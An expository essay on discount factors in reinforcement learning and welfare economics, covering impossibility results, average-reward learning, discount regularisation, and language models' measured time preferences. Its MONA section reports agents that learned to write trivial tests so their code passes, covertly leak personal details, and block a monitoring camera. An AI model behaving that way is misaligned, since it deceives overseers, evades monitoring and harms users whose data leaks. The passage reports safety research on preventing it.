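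One proof needs only utilities of 0 and 1. Suppose such a score exists. List all the fractions between 0 and 1 in some order, one for each generation. For any real number $p$ between 0 and 1, let the stream $x(p)$ give utility 1 to every generation whose fraction is below $p$, and 0 to the rest. Let $y(p)$ be the same stream with one of the 0s raised to 1. By Pareto, $y(p)$ scores higher than $x(p)$, so there is a gap between their scores.

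For a larger number $q$, the stream $x(q)$ has all the 1s of $x(p)$ and infinitely many more, while $y(p)$ has only one more. If that extra 1 belongs to a generation that has 0 in $x(q)$, swapping it with a 0 in $y(p)$ where $x(q)$ has a 1 keeps the score the same, by equal treatment. Either way, the resulting stream scores below $x(q)$ by Pareto, so the gap for $p$ lies entirely below the gap for $q$. Every real number between 0 and 1 therefore has a separate gap, and each gap contains a fraction that no other gap contains. But there are more real numbers than fractions, so the score cannot exist.

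*On the Impossibility of Representing Infinite Utility Streams* (Crespo, Núñez and Rincón-Zapatero, 2007) proves that no score can preserve the overtaking criterion either.

A ranking doesn't have to come from a score, and Lars-Gunnar Svensson proved in 1980 that complete rankings with both properties exist. His proof relies on the axiom of choice, a principle of set theory that allows infinitely many choices without a rule for making them. Zame shows that some such principle is necessary, since the existence of such a ranking can't be proved from the other standard axioms and a weaker choice axiom that is enough for most of economics. Even with the full axiom of choice, nobody can write down a particular ranking and prove that it has both properties. Luc Lauwers reached a similar result using a different method.

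Zame also claimed that any ranking with equal treatment must leave almost all pairs of streams tied or unranked. In a correction also titled *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?*, Greinecker and Nielsen give a counterexample that meets both conditions and strictly ranks almost every pair. They confirm Zame's other theorems. So a complete impartial ranking could leave almost no pairs tied, but no one could program an agent to use it.

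An agent may not need to rank every conceivable stream. In an MDP with finitely many states and actions, every stationary policy has an average reward and a bias, so ranking by average first and bias second can compare any two of these policies from a given start. This ranking also satisfies equal treatment and Pareto when applied to the policies' streams of expected rewards. The proof above does not apply because it requires streams far more varied than stationary policies can produce in one such environment.

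### Chichilnisky's compromise

In the 1990s, Graciela Chichilnisky replaced equal treatment with a weaker requirement, which she presents again in *Sustainable Development* (Chichilnisky, 2013). Her axioms require that neither the present nor the future alone determine society's choices. Discounting lets the present alone determine them, because once one stream has a higher discounted value than another, changes far enough in the future cannot reverse the ranking. Under average reward, only the future matters, because rewards in any finite stretch of time do not affect the average.

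A mixture can avoid both. For streams that settle down to a steady level, one example is

$$W = \theta\,(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t u_t + (1-\theta)\lim_{t\to\infty}u_t, \qquad 0 < \theta < 1,$$

where $u_t$ is utility at date $t$. The first part gives weight to the near future, and the second prevents a society from ignoring where it ends up. But $W$ violates equal treatment, since the first part still prefers utility to come early.

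It may also leave an agent without a best plan. Suppose utility is 1 per step, and a repair that costs 10 once would raise it to 2 from the next step on. With γ = 0.9, the later benefits are worth 9 at the time of the repair, so an ordinary discounting agent never makes it. With θ = 0.5, making the repair at date $T$ changes $W$ by

$$0.5 - 0.05 \times 0.9^T.$$

The agent prefers repairing on any date to never repairing, but it always prefers a later date to an earlier one, so it would keep postponing the repair.

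### Is the discounted return an objective?

Naik, Shariff and colleagues (2019), in *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem*, argue that discounted value is the wrong objective for continuing tasks, in which the agent learns over a single life with no episodes. An optimal policy is usually defined as one that has the highest discounted value in every state. Such a policy exists if the agent can choose its action separately for each state. Large problems have too many states for that, so the agent uses function approximation, such as a neural network with a limited number of parameters. It can then represent only some policies, and perhaps none of them is best in every state.

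Take a heating controller with two settings and no way to tell day from night. Day and night alternate, one step each. The first setting earns 10 by day and nothing at night, while the second earns nothing by day and 9.5 at night. With γ = 0.9, the values are:

| Setting | Value from day | Value from night | Average of the two values | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 52.6 | 47.4 | 50 | 5 |
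| Second | 45 | 50 | 47.5 | 4.75 |

The first setting is better when the agent starts in day and the second when it starts in night, so neither is better under the usual definition. Naik and colleagues conclude that the agent needs a single number for each policy. The natural candidate is an average of the policy's discounted values over states, and they weight each state by how often the policy visits it in the long run. In the table, this average is exactly ten times the average reward.

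This relationship always holds. Let $d(s)$ be the long-run share of time that a policy spends in state $s$, $r(s)$ its expected reward there and $\bar r$ its average reward. If the current state follows the distribution $d$, so does the next one. Averaging both sides of the policy's Bellman equation therefore gives

$$\sum_s d(s)\,v_\gamma(s) = \sum_s d(s)\,r(s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} d(s')\,v_\gamma(s'),$$

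and since the first sum on the right is $\bar r$,

$$\sum_s d(s)\,v_\gamma(s) = \frac{\bar r}{1-\gamma}.$$

The discount factor only rescales the result, so every γ below 1 ranks the policies in the same order as average reward does. Other discount functions also give this order if their weights have a finite sum, but the sum of hyperbolic weights is infinite in an endless task.

Standard algorithms choose the action with the highest discounted value in the current state instead of maximising this average, so their choice does depend on γ. In an example from Naik and colleagues, going left earns 1 immediately and going right earns 2 after five steps. Suppose both routes take five steps to return to the start, and the 2 arrives on the last step. Going right has twice the average reward, but the agent chooses it only if $2\gamma^4 > 1$, or γ above about 0.84. If the routes took a hundred steps,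 γ would have to be above about 0.993, so an agent with the common value of 0.99 would always go left.

One reply is to score each policy by its discounted value from the state or states where the agent starts. Dewanto and Gallagher describe this as the objective of discounted policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy's parameters directly. It gives every policy a number, so the claim in Naik and colleagues' title is too strong. They consider this option but object that it gives too much weight to the start of the agent's life when that life is long. Under this objective, a heating controller that starts at night would choose the second setting and earn 4.75 per step forever instead of 5.

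That objection is convincing if γ is only a mathematical convenience. But if the controller has a 10% chance of breaking down after each step, the second setting is the right choice at night, because it earns 50 on average before the breakdown and the first earns 47.4.

Another reply is to raise γ. With γ above 0.95, the first heating setting is better from both day and night. Naik and colleagues answer that the required value depends on unknown features of the environment and that learning becomes unstable near 1. Dewanto and Gallagher found a less extreme case: in the navigation task they used to compare discount factors, the critical value was about 0.83, and factors near it reached the best average reward or came close. But they report that the critical value is hard to find even when the environment is fully known. They also credit discounting with a theory that works for every finite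 MDP, but conclude that maximising average reward directly is worth pursuing. (The next section covers discounting as a training aid.)

### Learning from average reward

Average-reward algorithms can still use something like the Bellman equation. One version of Q-learning updates its estimate after each step by

$$q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[r - \hat g + \max_{a'} q(s',a')\big],$$

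where α is the learning rate and $\hat g$ is the current estimate of the best average reward. The algorithm subtracts this average from each reward instead of multiplying the next value by γ. The estimates then measure how much better or worse each action is than the long-run average, so they can stay finite in an endless task.

*Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (Kazemi, Perez and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to goals stated in a formal language. The method covers absolute liveness goals, which no finite stretch of behaviour can violate. An example is "eventually visit the charging station again and again". "Never enter the kitchen" does not qualify, because a single visit violates it permanently. The restriction suits average reward, which also does not depend on any finite stretch of behaviour.

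A small automaton tracks progress towards the goal and issues the rewards. The agent needs no prior model of the environment and learns in one uninterrupted run. It can also search the policies most likely to meet the goal for the one with the highest ordinary average reward. Kazemi and colleagues prove that the method converges. They report that it outperformed competing methods based on discounting in continuing tasks and that its training time was competitive in episodic tasks.

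The proof requires the environment to be communicating, meaning that the agent can get from any state to any other under some policy. Combining the environment with an automaton can break this condition, so Kazemi and colleagues designed theirs to preserve it. They also extend the results to weakly communicating environments, which may also contain states that the agent eventually leaves for good under any policy. The guarantee is for finite MDPs, so it does not show that average-reward learning is reliable with the large neural networks that concerned Naik and colleagues.

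The machine from the first section meets neither condition, because nobody can repair it once it is worn, and gentle running keeps it good forever. An agent that learns in a single run might try running it hard once and never get the good machine back. A discounting agent could make the same mistake, so for either agent the designer would have to allow resets or provide a simulator for practice.

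## Whether a training discount is a time preference

An engineer who sets γ to 0.99 usually isn't expressing a view about how much the future matters. Moghimi and colleagues observe that researchers tend to treat γ as a fixed part of the problem or as a setting to tune, and rarely consider its effect on the learned policy. If γ is only a setting, it seems pointless to object that it cannot represent present bias or equal concern for all generations. Naik and colleagues' argument that discounted value is the wrong objective for endless tasks also supports treating γ as a setting.

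Whether this objection works depends on which discount we mean. The evaluation γ is part of the task, and the designer would use it to judge the finished policy. The algorithm uses the training γ in its updates. The trained system's trade-offs between earlier and later outcomes need not match either number. Suppose the owner of the machine from the first section cares only about long-run earnings, so the evaluation γ is effectively 1, and an engineer trains a controller with γ = 0.9. The controller runs the machine gently, but so would a controller trained with any γ above 0.5, so we can't infer either number from its behaviour.

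*AdaGamma* treats γ as part of the problem when the goal is a discounted return, but treats a γ below 1 as a choice about how to estimate the return when the goal is undiscounted.

### Planning with a shorter horizon than the task

Training with a γ lower than the evaluation γ can produce a better policy, even when the policy is judged by the evaluation γ. Researchers call this discount regularisation because it works like other techniques that keep a learner from fitting noise in a small data set.

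Suppose a machine yields a reward of 2 per step forever, and a one-off adjustment would yield an extra 0.5 now. From a few trials, the agent estimates that the machine yields only 1.9 per step after the adjustment. With γ = 0.99, the apparent future loss is 0.1 × 0.99/0.01 = 9.9, so the agent refuses the adjustment. With the shorter horizon of γ = 0.8, the apparent loss is 0.4, so it accepts. Judged with γ = 0.99, refusing loses 0.5 if the drop was just bad luck in the trials, while accepting loses a net 9.4 if the drop is real. The shorter horizon therefore does better on average only if more than about 95% of such apparent drops are false.

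In *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) explain the effect by counting the policies that can be optimal when the rewards are fixed and the transition probabilities vary. With γ = 0, only the policy that takes the highest immediate reward in each state can be optimal (assuming no ties). As γ rises, more policies become optimal under some set of transition probabilities. With ten states and two actions, the number eventually reaches at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies, unless the highest reward is available in every state. An agent that chooses among more policies has more chances to pick one that looks good only in its data.

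They prove a bound on the resulting loss. Let $\gamma_e$ be the evaluation γ, $n$ the number of times the agent has tried each action in each state, and $|\Pi_\gamma|$ the number of policies that could be optimal. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the agent knows them, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the loss is no more than

$$\frac{\gamma_e-\gamma}{(1-\gamma_e)(1-\gamma)} + \frac{2}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\log\frac{2|S||A||\Pi_\gamma|}{\delta}},$$

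where $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions. The first term is the bias from planning with the wrong γ, and it disappears when $\gamma = \gamma_e$. The second comes from errors in the estimated model, and it grows with γ and shrinks with more data. The bound is loose. With $\gamma_e = 0.99$ and γ = 0.9, the first term alone is 90, when no policy can lose more than 100. It shows which way the trade-off runs but is little help in choosing a number.

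The experiments show the trade-off more directly. Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random environments with ten states and two actions, estimated a model of each from a small sample, and planned with different values of γ. They evaluated every policy with γ = 0.99. As the planning γ rose, the policies kept improving in the estimated model, but in the real environment they improved at first and then got worse. With between 50 and 500 observed transitions, the best planning γ averaged somewhere between 0.4 and 0.65, and it rose with the amount of data.

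Those values are very low, probably in part because each action in these environments leads to a random selection of states, so an early choice soon stops mattering. A γ of 0.5 would do much worse in a task where actions have lasting consequences, such as wearing out a machine.

### The same computation under another description

Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020), in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, show that an algorithm with a lower γ can be the same algorithm as one with the evaluation γ and a penalty on large value estimates. A standard learning rule moves its estimate $V$ of the current state in proportion to $r + \gamma V' - V$, where $V'$ is the estimate for the next state. This can be rewritten as

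$$r + \gamma V' - V = \frac{\gamma}{\gamma_e}\left[\frac{\gamma_e}{\gamma}\,r + \gamma_e V' - V - \frac{\gamma_e-\gamma}{\gamma}\,V\right].$$

The bracket contains an update with the higher factor $\gamma_e$, a larger reward, and a final term that pulls the estimate towards zero. With γ = 0.9 and $\gamma_e = 0.99$, the reward is 10% larger and the final term is a tenth of the estimate. An impatient designer and a patient but cautious one could therefore run programs that produce the same estimates at every step, and nobody could tell from the program alone whether its γ expresses a time preference.

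They also trained simulated robots with at most 200,000 steps of experience and scored them by undiscounted return, so the evaluation γ was 1. With 200,000 steps, training factors of about 0.99 did best. With less data, lower factors generally did better, though results varied widely between tasks. *On the Role of Discount Factor in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) likewise finds that a lower γ is needed when the data set is small or covers the possible situations poorly, though it biases the policy.

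*Rethinking Discount Regularization* (Rathnam, Parbhoo and colleagues, 2024) gives a reason for caution. It proves that planning with a discount $\gamma$ lower than the evaluation discount $\gamma_e$ gives the same best policy as planning with $\gamma_e$ while assuming that, with some fixed probability at each step, the agent jumps to a state drawn from a distribution that doesn't depend on its current state or action. For $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\gamma_e = 0.99$, that probability is 1/11. The best policy is the same because this possible jump adds the same amount to the value of every action.

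Statistically, this assumption amounts to adding imaginary observations to the data. With the same two factors, an action tried 100 times gets 10 imaginary observations and an action tried 10 times gets one. This is backwards, because the agent should trust the data most where it has the most data. In two of three small test environments, giving every action the same number of imaginary observations led to clearly better policies than lowering γ, and in the third the results were similar. So even as a purely statistical tool, lowering γ is often not the best option.

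### Language models and the end of the episode

When developers train a language model by reinforcement learning, an episode is often a single response, each step adds a token (a word or part of a word), and the reward arrives at the end. Discounting per token would penalise longer responses. With γ = 0.99, the reward for a correct answer 1,000 tokens long would be multiplied by about 0.00004 at the first token.

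Two published methods for training models to reason avoid this. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) sets γ = 1. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek, 2025) uses a method with no discount factor. It compares the reward of each answer with the average for a group of answers to the same question, and applies the result to every token in the answer. Two open reports are not enough to establish what every developer does, and the largest companies publish few such details.

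This is the fixed-lifetime discounting described in an earlier section, with the end of the episode as the cut-off. Suppose a coding model can fix a fault properly or patch it in a way that passes today's tests but fails in six months. If the reward depends only on today's tests, both fixes get the same reward. The later failure affects training only if the person or system assigning the reward predicts it.

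The training γ applies to the delay between a token and the reward for the answer, which may be a few seconds. A model that gives pension advice compares outcomes decades apart within its answer, but those decades take up no steps in training. It would therefore be a mistake to infer that γ = 1 has made the model patient, or that the model is indifferent to what happens after its response. The trade-offs it makes between earlier and later outcomes depend on the text it learned from and on which answers earned rewards, so they can only be found by measurement.

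### Asking models to choose

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues had language models choose between \$1,000 now and a sum from \$500 to \$30,000 after 1 to 60 months. For each delay, they fitted a curve to the choices to estimate the later sum that a model valued as much as \$1,000 now. They divided \$1,000 by that sum to get the weight the model gave to money after that delay. For GPT-4o, a model from 2024, a hyperbola fitted these weights closely and an exponential fitted them poorly. Across models, the hyperbola fitted better as size increased, and the exponential fitted worse.

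The paper infers that larger models place considerable weight on the future, but the shape of the curve alone cannot show this. After five years, a hyperbola with $k = 1$ per month leaves a weight of about 0.016, while an exponential with $γ = 0.99$ per month leaves 0.55. The main analysis excludes models whose answers did not produce a consistent curve, so it describes only models that behave as if they had a discount function.

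Other studies disagree about how much models discount. *LLM economicus?* (2024) found that every model it tested discounted more steeply than people do, over delays from a month to 50 years. Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, report that models discount less steeply than people, with values of $k$ below 0.005 compared with about 0.013. If these are rates per day, the usual unit for the questionnaire they used, a payment 30 days away has a weight of at least 0.87 for the models and about 0.72 for people. The studies used different models and questions, so the difference between their results may not reflect a trend over time. Reasoning in writing before answering increased present bias in a small model but made a larger one more patient.

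Some language models' choices may not reflect any discount function. Rios-Sialer and colleagues asked 30 models to choose between \$20,000 in six months and at least \$100,000 in ten years. In some prompts, the money had to arrive by a deadline of one to five years, which only the smaller sum could meet. Qwen3-4B, the small open model they studied most closely, chose consistently when there was no deadline. When there was one, it chose the larger sum about half the time, depending mainly on the order of the options. Only commercial models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 chose correctly at least 95% of the time, and the smaller Claude models reached that level by using a simple rule that failed at longer deadlines.

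*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) varied the delay and the extra payment for waiting. A model with any ordinary discount function should choose to wait more often as the payment rises and less often as the delay grows. Most of the models tested, including several trained to reason, did not show this pattern.

Estimated discount rates also depend on the wording of the prompt. *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?* (2023) estimated higher rates for GPT-3.5 when the prompts were in languages that mark the future tense strongly. Models may also reproduce what they have read about human choice. In an exchange printed in *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025), a model justified its switch to the later payment by describing hyperbolic discounting as a common human pattern. One exchange is weak evidence, but we would expect a hyperbolic curve to fit the choices of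 a system that imitates people in experiments, however that system chooses when it acts on someone's behalf.

A model that doesn't change, keeps no memory and isn't told the date is time invariant in Halevy's sense, because it receives the same question on day 30 as on day 0. If its choices follow a hyperbola, it would therefore plan to wait for the \$110 and then take the \$100, unless it had a record of its plan and a reason to follow it. The same choices by a person would not imply this reversal, because a person may not be time invariant.

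Rios-Sialer and colleagues also shifted these choices without retraining, by adding a fixed pattern to Qwen3-4B's internal activity. This multiplied the odds of a long-term answer over a short-term one by about 3.4, though larger changes made the model's writing worse. Whether or not this tendency is a time preference, nobody set it by choosing a γ.

### A short horizon on purpose

Some designers shorten the horizon for safety. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval (MONA). An overseer's judgement of each action at the time determines its entire reward, and later rewards never feed back to earlier actions. The overseer may consider the distant future when judging an action. The method is meant to prevent strategies in which an early step makes it easier to cheat later.

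Suppose a model writes tests for a program and then writes the program, earning a reward of 3 if the program passes. Proper tests get an approval score of 1, and the program passes them 60% of the time. Trivial tests get a score of 0.2, and the program always passes them. An agent that maximizes the expected total over both steps prefers trivial tests, by 3.2 to 2.8, while an agent trained on approval alone prefers proper tests, by 1 to 0.2.

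Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on a coding task of this kind, a loan-review task in which a model could covertly pass on personal details it was meant to remove, and a grid world in which an agent could block a camera monitoring it. Agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning learned to cheat in all three, and those trained with the myopic method did not. But a myopic agent can't use later results to learn which early steps help, so it may miss good plans that the overseer doesn't recognise. It can also still cheat within a single step. If the overseer waits to see the results before approving, the incentive to cheat returns.

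The training γ is effectively 0, but the agent may still make sacrifices for benefits decades away if the overseer approves. This resembles Pitis's construction with γ = 0, except that the overseer's forecast replaces the true value of what follows.

### When the objection succeeds

To test the objection, we can ask whether the designer would change γ if data and computing power were unlimited. Amit and colleagues scored their robots without discounting, so their designer would then have no statistical reason to keep γ below 1. The objection succeeds there, because 0.99 was a way of coping with limited experience rather than a view about time. If γ represents a known risk of breakdown, more data would not change it, but it still describes the task and not impatience. The designer of a myopic agent would also keep γ at 0, for safety. γ expresses a time preference if the designer would keep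 it below 1 even with perfect information and can give no reason except that later rewards matter less.

A training discount still affects how a policy treats the future, and the objection fails if it denies this. According to Rathnam and colleagues, designers use reduced discount factors in mobile health, medicine and education, especially where data are scarce. Suppose a treatment planner works in monthly steps and a drug causes harm after two years. The harm has a weight of 0.79 with γ = 0.99, but only 0.08 with γ = 0.9. An engineer who chose 0.9 to reduce noise has no view about the patient's later health, but the planner may still recommend the drug. The engineer can check for this by scoring the finished policy with the evaluation γ, which requires someone to decide how much weight to give harm two years away.
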